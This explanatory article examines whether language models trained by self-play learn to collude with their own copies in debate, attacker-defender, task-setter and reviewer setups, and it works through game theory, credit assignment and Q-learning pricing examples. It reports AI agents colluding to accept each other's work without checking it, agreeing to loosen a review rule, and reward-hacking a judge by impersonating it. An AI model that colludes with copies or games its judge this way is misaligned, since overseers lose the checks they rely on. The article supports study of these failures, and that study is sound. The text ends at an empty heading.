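# Can models trained against copies of themselves learn to collude with themselves?

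## What would it mean for a model to collude with itself?

Self-play trains a machine-learning model with a copy of itself as its opponent or partner. The copy has the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or weights from the same training run, such as those of an earlier version. Self-play became well known through games. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of training methods for the video game StarCraft II, gives the Go program AlphaGo as an example.

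Developers now also use self-play on language models. One copy attacks another, argues against it, sets it problems or reviews its work, and the developer relies on the two to oppose or check each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can fail, warns that many promising approaches to AI safety depend on systems not cooperating with each other. Those approaches may be insufficient if advanced systems learn to collude without anyone's knowledge.

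### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behavior to get more reward in future. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) explains how these terms apply to language models. The situation is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the language model is the policy. The reward often arrives only when the response is complete. It can come from a person, a program that checks the answer, or another model.

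Policy gradient methods use the reward to adjust the weights directly. Suppose the model writes response *y* to prompt *x* and earns reward *R*. The training program then moves the weights in the direction

*R* × ∇ log π(*y* | *x*),

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the policy gives to that response, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that raises its logarithm fastest. A positive *R* makes the response more likely next time and a negative *R* makes it less likely. Many current systems use a variant called group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt. If four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the successful ones count as +1 and the others as −1. If all four earn the same reward, the differences vanish and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

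Credit assignment is the rule that decides which actions each reward reinforces. In the simplest scheme, every token of a response gets the same credit, so a critic that wins with one sound objection and three paragraphs of empty rhetoric will produce more of both. The update also doesn't depend on why a reward was high. If two copies happen to go easy on each other and both score well, the same kind of update that trains a model to solve equations will make them go easier still, even if neither plans to.

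### Three ways for a model to meet itself

In the most literal form of self-play, all the roles share one set of weights and differ only in their prompts, so training one role changes the others. In another form, the learner plays against a frozen earlier copy of itself. *ColosseumRL* (2019), a framework for games with several players, trained an agent against fixed copies of itself and updated the opponents only once the agent won 50 or 80 percent of games. A variant kept the last 4 or 16 versions and played against all of them. A developer can also train a population of sibling models together, each with its own weights. *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, trained an attacking model at the same time as a diverse collection of defending models.

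Real systems mix these forms. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the task-setter and the solver started as the same base model and then trained in turns. The solver stayed fixed at its latest version while the task-setter trained.

Collusion could develop differently in each case. If the players share weights, a single update can make both more lenient. A frozen copy can't learn to reciprocate leniency, though it keeps any leniency it learned before it was frozen. Siblings can adapt to one another, but both will become lenient only if each one's own training rewards it.

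### Four arrangements that rely on opposition

In **debate**, one copy defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge (a person or a model) gives the verdict that sets their rewards. This setup was proposed in 2018 in the hope that an opponent would expose flaws the judge would miss alone. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one model played both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticizes her solution. A weaker model with frozen weights judged them, and when Alice earned *r*, Bob earned 1 − *r*.

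*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes a game in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker moves first, writing a prompt meant to draw out a harmful response, and the defender tries to answer safely.

**Task-setter and solver.** One copy writes problems and the other attempts them, often several times each, while a program checks the answers. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common reward for the task-setter of 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, provided the solver neither always succeeds nor always fails. The solver earns reward for correct answers, so it benefits from easier problems, while the task-setter benefits from harder ones that the solver can still sometimes solve.

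In a worker-and-reviewer setup, one copy does a task and another decides whether to accept the result. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied a version in which two copies each do a task and then review each other's work. A reviewer is allowed to accept the work only after receiving its complete log.

### Collusion and three things that resemble it

Players collude when they are supposed to oppose or check each other but instead act so that both gain reward at the expense of whoever the opposition was meant to serve. The collusion is tacit if they never communicate an agreement. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, recorded both explicit and tacit collusion in a version of the worker-and-reviewer game. One pair of agents running Google's Gemini model wrote "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable", although the rule required the full log. None of the 15 pairs running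 OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna made such an agreement, but they still came to accept each other's work without checking it.

Other definitions put more weight on secrecy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says that collusion has no universal definition but generally refers to secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also describes it as secret collaboration. Secrecy is a poor criterion for trained copies. The Gemini pair made its agreement in a chat that the experimenter could read, and a policy gradient can strengthen a joint habit that neither copy puts into words. Intent is also hard to establish, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* acknowledges for simple systems such as trading algorithms, but researchers can measure who gained and who lost.

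Who loses depends on the arrangement. Colluding debaters would harm the person who acts on the verdict. An attacker that goes easy on its defender leaves the model's eventual users exposed to attacks it never tried in training. If a task-setter gives its solver problems that suit them both, the developer pays for training that teaches the solver little. A reviewer that approves work without checking it properly harms whoever relies on that work. The requirement that *both* players gain is hard to meet, especially when their rewards always add up to the same total, as Alice's and Bob's do, and several failures that look like collusion do not meet it.

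One is **collapse**, in which the players stop opposing each other during training, whether or not either gains. For example, a defender might learn to refuse every request, including harmless ones. No attack succeeds, so every attack earns the same reward, and the attacker drifts into writing small talk. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) write of "implicit coordination or collusion between roles" when one model plays attacker and defender. But they analyze a loss of pressure on the defender in a game where one role's gain is the other's loss, which is collapse under the definition used here.

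**Shared error** is a different case, in which both copies miss the same fault. Suppose a model wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. As worker, it writes a calendar program with that bug, and as reviewer, it passes the program because it doesn't recognize the bug. It would also pass another author's program with the same bug. Such agreement can be common. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), a self-play system for questions about video, sampled eight answers to each question from one model. With the smaller of its two models, all eight agreed on a wrong answer in 21.3 percent of cases.

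The remaining behavior that can be mistaken for collusion is **exploitation of the judge** by one player. A debater might learn to end every speech with "as every textbook confirms" because the judge votes for any speech that ends that way. This isn't collusion, even if the verdicts are wrong, because the debater's opponent loses. Kenton and colleagues saw this kind of exploitation in early experiments without word limits. The critiques by one player, Bob, grew much longer, and he won on almost all problems because the judge favored long answers.

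### Telling them apart

Three tests help separate these cases: replacing one copy with an independently trained partner, training only one side to exploit the other, and comparing the outcome with ground truth (answers already known to be right). The table shows the results to expect under each explanation.

| | Replace one copy | Train one side alone | Compare with ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
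| **Collusion** | The joint gain shrinks or disappears | The trained side finds easy wins that the copy had passed up | Rewards stay high while the checking fails |
| **Collapse** | A partner that still opposes does better than the copy did | Easy wins appear, unless the other side refuses everything | Performance stalls or falls |
| **Shared error** | A partner with different blind spots finds the fault | The trained side may learn to see the fault, but slowly if it lacks the knowledge | Both copies agree on the same wrong answers |
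| **Exploitation of the judge** | The exploiting player keeps winning | Its trick grows stronger | Verdicts drift away from the right answers |

The replacement test is a form of cross-play, which means testing a model with partners or opponents from other training runs or checkpoints (saved stages of training). It works because copies that train together often settle on conventions, arbitrary ways of acting that succeed only with partners who learned them too. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that learn to avoid each other by swerving left or right. Either choice works perfectly within a training run, but robots from different runs crash half the time. Collusion can also depend on having trained together. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) took simple pricing programs that had learned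 to keep prices high together and paired them with rivals from other training runs. The collusion consistently broke down, and the programs went back to competitive prices.

However, a drop in cooperation after a swap does not prove that a private convention existed. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), large language models played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The large models cooperated every time with their own copies and with one another. When a smaller model betrayed them, they betrayed it in return. A tester who had tried only the small partner might have concluded that the large models cooperated only with their copies. Tests should therefore use several partners from separate runs. Kenton and colleagues also used cross-play,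 but between nearby checkpoints of a single run. That was suitable for checking whether Alice and Bob were still improving, but two checkpoints of one run may share the same lenient habits.

The replacement test has to record what the remaining player does as well as what the pair achieves. When Cahyono replaced one colluding agent with a fresh one that had no memory of the game, and stopped the reward, the two agents never both accepted each other's work. But the agent that stayed still accepted unchecked work in 73, 99 or 56 percent of its verdicts, depending on the model. The pricing programs had adapted to a particular rival, whereas Cahyono's agents had come to treat a summary as sufficient evidence from any partner.

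Training one side alone takes more work. Researchers freeze one player and train the other anew, solely to beat it. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained its attackers this way, against a frozen defender, before training both sides together, and the same procedure can serve as an audit. If the new attacker quickly finds holes that the old one ignored, the old opposition was weak. Telling collusion from collapse then requires checking whether both players earned more reward before the renewed attack than during it. If the new attacker finds nothing, the defender may be strong, or the training may have been too short. The defender may also refuse everything, which makes it unbeatable but useless, so the audit needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

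A critic can also go quiet without colluding. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob alone on a fixed set of Alice's solutions, this time with the right answers available. When they rewarded Bob for labeling solutions correct or incorrect, he learned to do it accurately. When they rewarded him for moving the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly, and they suspect this was because the judge was hard to persuade or the feedback was noisy. Such a critic might stop raising true objections because they are not rewarded.

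Checking answers against ground truth shows whether reward has diverged from accuracy. This is the most direct evidence of harm, but it reveals the least about the cause. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained one model to both set and solve tasks, and rewarded the solver for agreement among its own 16 answers. Without a filter on the tasks, the agreement reward approached its maximum within about 200 steps while accuracy fell almost to zero. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, reward and accuracy diverged even in a comparison run where Alice had no opponent to collude with. She learned to write text that impersonated the judge, and her reward rose as her accuracy fell.

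Checking work against ground truth can also miss collusion. In Luo and colleagues' study, the workers were right about 87 percent of the time. Untrained reviewers accepted work without the required log in 72.5 percent of their verdicts, but because the work was usually sound, they accepted incorrect work in only 10.5 percent. Someone who looked only at the finished work would have found few errors, even though the reviewers had stopped checking. Planting faults avoids this problem. Cahyono let the complete logs through and made one agent's work faulty. Agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45, 0 of 45 and 2 of 45 cases across three models. They could see the faults once they had the evidence, so a shared blind spot does not explain their earlier leniency.

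### In the weights or in the conversation

Training can change a model's weights so that it learns to collude and brings that tendency to every new conversation. A model with fixed weights can also learn to collude within one long interaction, from feedback that accumulates in its memory. Researchers call this learning in context.

Luo and colleagues traced the second route in detail. Their agents played ten episodes under a rule against accepting work without its log, but their messages were too short to carry the log, so following the rule meant rejecting everything. After each episode, both agents saw a reward of 10 points for every verdict that matched the true quality of the work. If the partner's work is right with probability *p*, accepting it without the log scores 10*p* on average and rejecting it scores 10(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.87, those averages are 8.7 and 1.3 points. No agent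 accepted work without the log in the first episode, but by the sixth every agent had done so. The change came about through private notes that the agents wrote to themselves. In recordings from an earlier study of the same game, 98 of 100 agents running the same model, Qwen3.6, wrote a note loosening the rule before they first broke it.

In Cahyono's experiments, memory also kept the collusion going after the reward had stopped. Wiping both agents' memories ended it in every recorded pair, but deleting only part of the memory, such as the chat or the private notes, left it going in eight of nine combinations of model and deleted part. While the reward continued, agents whose memories had been wiped could learn to collude again. Within five episodes, all 15 pairs of one model were colluding again, but only 2 of 15 pairs of another were.

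Changes in the weights have a different effect. After Luo and colleagues trained their model to follow the rule, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65 percent to 1 percent, with the same prompts, memory and misleading feedback. When a trained agent faced an untrained one, it accepted without the log in only 8.5 percent of its verdicts, while its untrained partner still did so in 69 percent. The trained agent's new behavior therefore did not depend on its partner.

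Luo and colleagues point out that training could also reinforce collusion, because a reward based on outcomes alone would favor the same shortcut that agents had found in conversation. This is an inference from the payoffs, but it follows directly from how policy gradients work. A habit formed over ten episodes could therefore become part of the model through training. The simplest way to check is to start a fresh conversation. If an agent accepts unchecked work in its first episode, when it has no memory to learn from, the habit is already in the model.

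## Does a zero-sum reward rule collusion out?

One way to prevent collusion is to leave the players nothing to gain from it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) made debate a zero-sum game, in which one debater can raise its chance of winning only by lowering the other's. Kenton and colleagues used rewards of *r* and 1 − *r*, which add up to 1 instead of 0, but subtracting 0.5 from each makes the game zero-sum without changing which strategies are best.

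### Why opponents have nothing to trade

Suppose Alice and Bob can each attack the other's case or hold back. If both attack or both hold back, the judge finds them equally convincing and gives each 0.5. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 0.9 and the other gets 0.1.

Under a truce, each would get 0.5, the same as if both attacked, and either could get 0.9 by breaking it. They couldn't agree on any other deal either, because any deal that gives Alice more than 0.5 gives Bob less, and he can guarantee himself at least 0.5 by attacking.

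The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, makes this argument general. It allows mixed strategies, in which a player chooses among its actions with set probabilities. Let *A* be the table of Alice's rewards, and let *x* and *y* be Alice's and Bob's mixed strategies. In the form given by Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, the theorem is

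max*ₓ* min*ᵧ* *x*ᵀ*Ay* = min*ᵧ* max*ₓ* *x*ᵀ*Ay* = *V*.

The left side is the most Alice can guarantee herself whatever Bob does. The middle is the lowest reward Bob can hold her to. Since the two are equal, any agreement that gives Alice more than *V* leaves Bob with less than he could have secured alone. In the debate above, *V* is 0.5.

The theorem assumes two players, a finite number of strategies and rewards that always add up to the same total. A debate with a length limit has a finite number of possible transcripts, so it meets the condition on strategies. The conditions on players and rewards are easier to break by accident. When Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 two-player games with random payoffs, very few came close to a constant total. A designer therefore has to make the total constant on purpose and keep it constant whenever the reward is adjusted.

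Even an exactly constant total reward doesn't guarantee a useful debate. The theorem describes the best play, which training may not reach. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to point out lies, so that one can then win by lying again. The best play may also be worthless, as when a defender refuses every request. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) therefore sets a stricter standard. A debate design succeeds only if *every* equilibrium leads the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly.

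### A small cost makes a truce worthwhile

Now suppose that attacking lowers the attacker's reward by 0.1, perhaps because a good attack takes more words and the training program penalizes length. The table gives Alice's reward first.

| | Bob holds back | Bob attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice holds back** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.8 |
| **Alice attacks** | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.4 |

The total is no longer constant. It is 1.0 if both hold back, 0.9 if one attacks and 0.8 if both do. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking earns Alice 0.3 more whatever Bob does (0.8 instead of 0.5, or 0.4 instead of 0.1), and the same is true for Bob. In a single debate both should therefore attack, although each would get 0.1 more if both held back. Holding back together also earns them more than taking turns to attack alone, which would average 0.45 each. If both hold back, they are colluding, because both gain reward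 while the judge loses the criticism the debate was meant to provide.

Some departures from a constant total reward are harmless. Kenton and colleagues deducted reward from critiques and rebuttals that ran over a word limit, in proportion to the excess. They also gave a player −1 instead of its usual reward if it failed to produce its reasoning in the required format. Both penalties change the total, but they give the debaters little reason to collude. Each player can avoid the format penalty on its own, and a critique within the word limit incurs no length penalty. A penalty on every word would be closer to the example, because each debater would write more to counter the other, even though both would keep more reward if they both wrote less.

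Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in some preliminary runs. Draws keep the total reward constant only if each side gets half of the winner's reward. If the reward were 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.6 to each side for a draw, two evenly matched debaters would do better to steer every debate toward a draw.

Shared bonuses can be worse than shared penalties. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but rejected the idea because the designers have no ready definition of honesty, so the debaters could collude by telling consistent lies. They also raised a more extreme possibility, in which a debater hacks the software that runs the debate so that both sides win forever. The rewards the debaters received would then no longer be zero-sum, even though the written rules still were.

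### Threats can hold a truce together

In a single debate, debaters follow their incentive to attack. But if the same debaters meet repeatedly and remember earlier debates, each can threaten to punish an attack. Under a strategy called grim trigger, a debater doesn't attack until its opponent does, and then attacks in every later debate.

Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each round of delay. Keeping the truce is worth 0.5 + 0.5δ + 0.5δ² + …, or 0.5/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth 0.8 now and 0.4 in every later round. The truce therefore holds if

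0.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.8 + 0.4δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 0.5 ≥ 0.8 − 0.4δ, so δ must be at least 0.75. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* that the discount factor can also stand for the chance that the game continues after each round. If that chance is 0.75, the debaters play three more rounds on average. An attack gains 0.3 once and loses 0.1 in each of those three rounds, so it just breaks even.

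If the penalty for attacking is *c* instead of 0.1, the threshold becomes 1 − 2.5*c*, for penalties below 0.4. A penalty of 0.01 requires a discount factor of 0.975, or about 39 further rounds. With no penalty, the threshold is 1, which no discount factor below 1 can reach. This agrees with the argument by Irving and colleagues that letting debaters remember past debates does not change the best play in a zero-sum game.

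Grim trigger is one case of a broader result called the folk theorem. If players are patient enough, repeated play can sustain almost any average rewards that the game makes possible, provided each player gets more than the lowest reward the others could force on it. In the example, that minimum is 0.4, because a debater whose opponent always attacks can still get 0.4 by attacking back. A full truce gives both players more than this, and so do some unequal deals. If both hold back in nine debates out of ten and Alice attacks alone in the tenth, she averages 0.53 and Bob 0.46. Without the penalty for attacking, the minimum rises to 0.5 each, and the total is always 1, so no deal can give both players more than their minimum.

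Askenazi-Golan and colleagues proved a version for players that remember only a limited number of recent rounds, as a computer program must. It assumes each player can see exactly what the other did. They also studied Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation. Q-learners that start close enough to one of these equilibria will probably stay there if their learning steps are small. So a truce can survive continued learning, but the proof does not show that learners starting elsewhere will reach one.

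There are reasons to doubt that debaters would learn to hold back. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) point out in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* that a player must remember whether its opponent held back last time in order to reciprocate. Even with memory, it remains an equilibrium for both players to always attack, and in a simple repeated prisoner's dilemma they found that learners can be drawn to this equilibrium more strongly than to cooperation. In debate training, each debate is usually a fresh episode, so a debater can't punish an attack from an earlier one. It could if a series of debates took place inside one long episode, with the transcript still in view.

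### With three players, two can gain at the third's expense

A constant total reward protects against collusion by *all* the players, because they can't all gain at once. But if there are three players, two can still gain by taking from the third. For example, if three debaters compete for a fixed reward, two could agree to attack only the third.

Hughes and colleagues tested how often such an opportunity creates a social dilemma, a situation in which two players would both do better by cooperating but greed or fear can keep them from doing so. They generated 1,000 symmetric constant-sum games with three players and two actions, and fixed one player's strategy. In 54 percent of the games, at least one of the fixed strategies they tried put the other two players in a social dilemma.

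The learners that Hughes and colleagues trained did not take these opportunities. In one game, if one player acts differently from the other two, that player gets nothing and the other two split a reward of 1. If the third player always chooses the same action, the others can both choose the opposite and get one half each. But learners that followed the gradient of their own rewards almost always ended up copying the third player, which left everyone with one third. The agents formed alliances only after the researchers added a way for them to sign contracts.

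A debate with more than two debaters can still be split into zero-sum contests between pairs. Irving and colleagues suggested using a different pair at every step and having the judge choose a winner within each pair. But the judge would then have to assess individual statements in the middle of an argument, which may be much harder than judging the whole debate.

### Incentives that reach across episodes

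A debater that holds back in one round may face a more lenient opponent in the next, because that opponent will be a copy of it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) isolated this kind of incentive by having an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Defecting always raises the agent's reward in the current round and lowers it in the next, so a learner that maximizes only its current reward should defect every time.

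With the debate payoffs, holding back would lower the agent's payoff by 0.3 now and raise it by 0.4 in the next round, when its opponent is the lenient version of itself that it has just created. An agent that looks ahead should hold back if 0.4δ exceeds 0.3, which gives the same threshold of 0.75. The agent itself benefits from its leniency, so no threat is necessary here.

Training that ignores later episodes should remove this incentive, but it doesn't always. *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes experiments with this kind of game in which Q-learning sometimes learned to cooperate even when the algorithm ignored future rewards. A form of population-based training, which trains many agents and keeps the best performers, also selected for cooperation. Choosing which agents to keep can reward effects that each agent's own training ignores. For instance, if a developer has agents play 100 games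 and keeps the one that does best in the last game, selection favors any behavior in the first 99 that helps in the last.

The same thing could happen to debaters without anyone planning it. Suppose a developer trains several models by self-play and keeps the one with the highest average reward. A model that always attacks averages 0.4 against its copy, and a model that always holds back averages 0.5, so the developer keeps the lenient one. If attacking carried no penalty, every model would average 0.5 against its own copy, and selecting for average reward could not favor leniency. Choosing models by their results against a fixed set of outside opponents would avoid the problem, as long as lenient models score worse against those opponents.

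### Which actions each reward reinforces

Credit assignment can produce a truce within a single episode, with no memory, threats or selection. Take one shared policy that holds back with probability *p*, and write *p*_A and *p*_B for that probability when the model plays Alice and Bob. From the payoff table, Alice's expected reward is

0.4 − 0.3*p*_A + 0.4*p*_B.

Her own restraint costs her 0.3, and Bob's restraint gives her 0.4. Bob's expected reward is the same with the two letters swapped.

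If the training program credits each role's actions only with that role's reward, Alice's actions and Bob's actions each contribute a gradient of −0.3 on *p*, so the model learns to attack. This happens even though both roles share one network and one value of *p*, because the update for Alice's actions leaves out their effect on Bob's reward.

If the program instead credits both roles' actions with the sum of the two rewards, the credit for a player's restraint includes the 0.4 it gives the other player. Each player's restraint then changes the sum by −0.3 + 0.4 = +0.1, so the model learns the truce. Without the penalty for attacking, the two effects are −0.4 and +0.4, which cancel.

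| Reward credited to each action | Attacking costs 0.1 | Attacking costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The role's own reward** | −0.3 (learns to attack) | −0.4 (learns to attack) |
| **The sum of both rewards** | +0.1 (learns the truce) | 0 (learns nothing) |

Suppose *p* is one half, so that each player averages 0.45, and in one episode Alice attacks while Bob holds back. Own-reward credit compares each player's reward with that average, so Alice's attack gets +0.35 and Bob's restraint gets −0.35. Both updates make attacking more likely. Joint credit compares the total reward with the average total. Both are 0.9 in this episode, so neither action becomes more or less likely. Joint credit changes the model only when both players hold back, for a total of 1.0, or both attack, for a total of 0.8.

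Joint credit adds the debaters' rewards, *r* and 1 − *r*, so the contest between them cancels out and the gradient depends only on the penalty for attacking. Even a small penalty, such as one for length, can decide what the model learns, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Totals of 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98 therefore produce the same training signals as totals of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The judge's random errors don't hide the difference, because whatever they add to *r* they subtract from 1 − *r*.

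*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for the zero-cost case. In its setup, a model writes one response containing a strategy for each side of a zero-sum game. The program scores that response once as the row player, for reward *r*, and once as the column player, for −*r*, then normalizes all the rewards together. The rewards average zero, so the response gets credit of *r*/σ and −*r*/σ, where σ is their standard deviation, and the two updates cancel. A separate term that keeps the model near its starting point may still move the weights, but it contains no information about the game. The proof does not cover setups where separate copies play the two sides or where rewards are normalized separately for each role.

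Experiments with separate outputs for each role support both rows of the table. Lerer and Peysakhovich changed the video game Pong so that scoring a point gave a player a reward of 1 and its opponent a reward of −2. Players trained by self-play on their own rewards competed to score, while those trained on the sum of both rewards gently hit the ball back and forth. The gentle players were also easy to exploit, scoring 18 points lower against a competitive opponent than a competitive player did.

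The own-reward result has also appeared in language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used GRPO to train models from several families by self-play on games where individual and joint interests conflict. All of them ended up playing greedily. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they became less cooperative during training. That was a failure for researchers who wanted cooperative agents, but the designer of a debate wants the greedy choice, which is to attack.

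Current self-play systems for language models can meet this condition even when both players share every weight. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one model played both sides of games such as tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker, and each side's turns got credit only for that side's result. Kenton and colleagues separated the roles even more strictly. For each problem, their program picked one turn at random, treated the earlier turns as fixed text, sampled several alternatives for the chosen turn and played each to the end. Only the chosen turn affected the gradient.

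*SPIRAL* also subtracts a separate running average, or baseline, from each role's rewards, since one side may have an advantage such as moving first. Without these baselines, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), which uses the same method, warns that a single baseline for both roles biases the gradient. In the basic policy gradient, however, a constant baseline changes only the gradient's noise, not its average direction, so it can make training unstable but can't turn −0.3 into +0.1. Assigning the debaters' sides at random wouldn't change that sign either, since the payoffs are the same for both.

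For debaters that don't remember earlier debates, credit assignment therefore matters more than shared weights or an exactly constant total. Crediting each debater with only its own reward favors attacking, even with a length penalty, as long as an attack gains more reward than the penalty removes. A constant total is still useful as a second safeguard. If a programming mistake merges the two roles' rewards, debaters with a constant total will learn nothing from the contest, whereas debaters penalized for attacking would learn to stop attacking. A developer can check for this mistake by training on a toy debate with the payoffs above and seeing whether the model learns to attack.

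## Do simple reinforcement learners collude with copies of themselves?

Simple reinforcement learners often end up cooperating with their training partners, even when each one learns only from its own reward. Most of the evidence comes from a method called Q-learning, in repeated games where the players remember the previous round.

### How Q-learning works

A Q-learner keeps a table with one entry for each combination of a situation *s* and an action *a*. The entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) estimates the total reward from taking that action now and the best-looking actions from then on, with the discount factor δ shrinking later rewards. Suppose the learner takes action *a*, receives reward *r* and finds itself in situation *s*′. It then updates the entry it has just used:

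*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + δ max*ₐ′* *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

The bracket is the gap between the new estimate and the old one, and the step size α sets how much of that gap the update closes. The learner normally takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it explores by taking another. Each update changes only the entry for the action taken, so a Q-learner can keep a wrong estimate forever if it never tries that action.

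### Two players with one table

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2025) studies the most literal form of self-play, in which two players share a single Q-table. The players remember only what each of them did in the previous round. The paper proves that they can start out always defecting and learn to cooperate.

An example shows the steps. Say that each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that a player who defects alone gets 4 while the other gets 0. Let δ be 0.6. Mutual defection forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 to each player, and mutual cooperation forever is worth 7.5. Suppose the table starts like this:

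| Previous round | Value of defecting | Value of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| **Both defected** | 4 | 3 |
| **Both cooperated** | 6 | 5 |

Defecting has the higher value in both rows, so the players begin by defecting. Each round of mutual defection gives them only 1, which lowers the entry of 4 toward 2.5. Once it drops below 3, cooperating has the higher value. Both players use the same entry, so they switch to cooperating in the same round, and each gets 3.

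After that round of cooperation, the second row applies. It still favors defecting, so the players defect together, then cooperate together, and keep alternating. Starting from a round of defection, this alternation is worth 4.375, so the entry of 6 falls toward that number. Once it drops below 5, the players cooperate after mutual cooperation too. From then on they cooperate in every round, and the entry for cooperating rises from 5 toward 7.5.

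The proof depends on these starting values. After mutual defection, the value of cooperating must start between 2.5 and 4.375. Otherwise, either the players never try cooperating or the proof doesn't cover them. After mutual cooperation, it must start between 4.375 and 7.5. When Bertrand and colleagues broke any one of their conditions in simulations, the players did not reach the same policy.

That policy is called Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift. A player cooperates if both players did the same thing in the previous round and defects if they did different things. A player that defects alone gains 1 in that round (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 in the next (1 instead of 3), because both players then defect. Pavlov is therefore stable in this example if δ is above one half.

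The argument depends on the players sharing a table. The debaters in the earlier example learned to attack because own-reward credit compared attacking with holding back against the same opponent. Here the players always switch together, so neither gets 0 for cooperating alone, and the comparison is in effect between cooperating together and defecting together. Bertrand and colleagues call this self-play assumption the main limitation of their proof, but they cite simulations in which players with separate tables still cooperated most of the time.

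Exploration occasionally makes the players act differently. The researchers proved that cooperation still emerges with high probability if exploration is rare and the steps are small, although the players may end up alternating instead of reaching Pavlov. When players explored 20 percent of the time, no simulated run reached cooperation. A small neural network trained in place of the table also learned Pavlov, after about 6,000 iterations. It had first played against a random opponent, which taught it to defect but also to expect higher rewards than mutual defection brings.

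Pavlov could not sustain a truce under the debate payoffs from the earlier example. A debater who breaks the truce gains 0.3 and then loses only 0.1 in the one round of mutual attack that follows, so breaking it is worthwhile at any discount factor. For Pavlov to work, the cost of attacking would have to be above 0.2 instead of 0.1. Otherwise, only a longer punishment, such as grim trigger's, could sustain the truce.

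### Two learners set prices

Competition between sellers is meant to serve customers, who pay more if the sellers keep prices high together. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two Q-learners set prices in a simulated market. Each learner had its own table, took both prices from the previous round as input and learned from its own profit. Each could choose from 15 prices, so there were 225 possible pairs of previous prices to learn about.

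The products are similar but not identical, so undercutting a rival wins many of its customers but not all of them. A firm that charges *p* while its rival charges *p*′ sells

*q* = exp(8 − 4*p*) / [exp(8 − 4*p*) + exp(8 − 4*p*′) + 1]

and earns *p* − 1 on each unit. If both charge about 1.47, neither gains by changing its price alone. This is the competitive price, and it earns each firm about 0.22 per round. Their joint profit is highest at about 1.93, where each earns about 0.34. Economists measure collusion by the profit gain,

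Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the firms' average profit, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the profit at the jointly best price. Calvano and colleagues' learners reached a profit gain of 85 percent, or about 0.32 per firm in each round.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one learner to undercut the other for a single round. The rival cut its price in response, and then both prices returned to their old level. The researchers interpreted this as punishment followed by forgiveness.

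Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of learners in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. On average, prices settled at about 1.78, two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the jointly best one. When one learner was forced to undercut, its rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs. In 98 percent of pairs, both learners returned to their earlier pattern, usually within a few rounds. The undercut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. On average, the undercutting learner gained 0.035 immediately and lost 0.208 later.

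There is also evidence from real markets. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, describes a study of German gas stations by Assad and colleagues. Margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change much when a station adopted one alone. The researchers could not observe what the algorithms had learned, so the study cannot show whether they used punishments like those in the simulations.

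### Punishment or poor exploration

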